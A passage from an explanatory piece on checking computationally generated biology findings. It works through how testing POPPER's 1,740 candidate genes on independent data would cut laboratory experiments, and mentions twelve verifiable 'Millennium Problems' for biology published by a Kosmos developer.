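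The shortage makes an independent second test more valuable, even if that test is purely computational. If the laboratory ran experiments on all 1,740 of POPPER's genes, it would run 15 for every real regulator on the list. If it first tested the genes on independent data that didn't share a bias with the original data, 174 genes would remain, or fewer than two experiments per regulator. If half of the false findings shared a bias with the new data, 945 genes would remain, or about ten experiments per regulator. An hour spent finding a dataset with different flaws can therefore save more laboratory time than another round of analysis.

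Researchers can also choose questions whose answers they can check. In September 2026, Samuel Rodriques, one of the developers of Kosmos, published twelve "Millennium Problems" for biology. Each has a measurable answer that a standard laboratory can verify within days to weeks.
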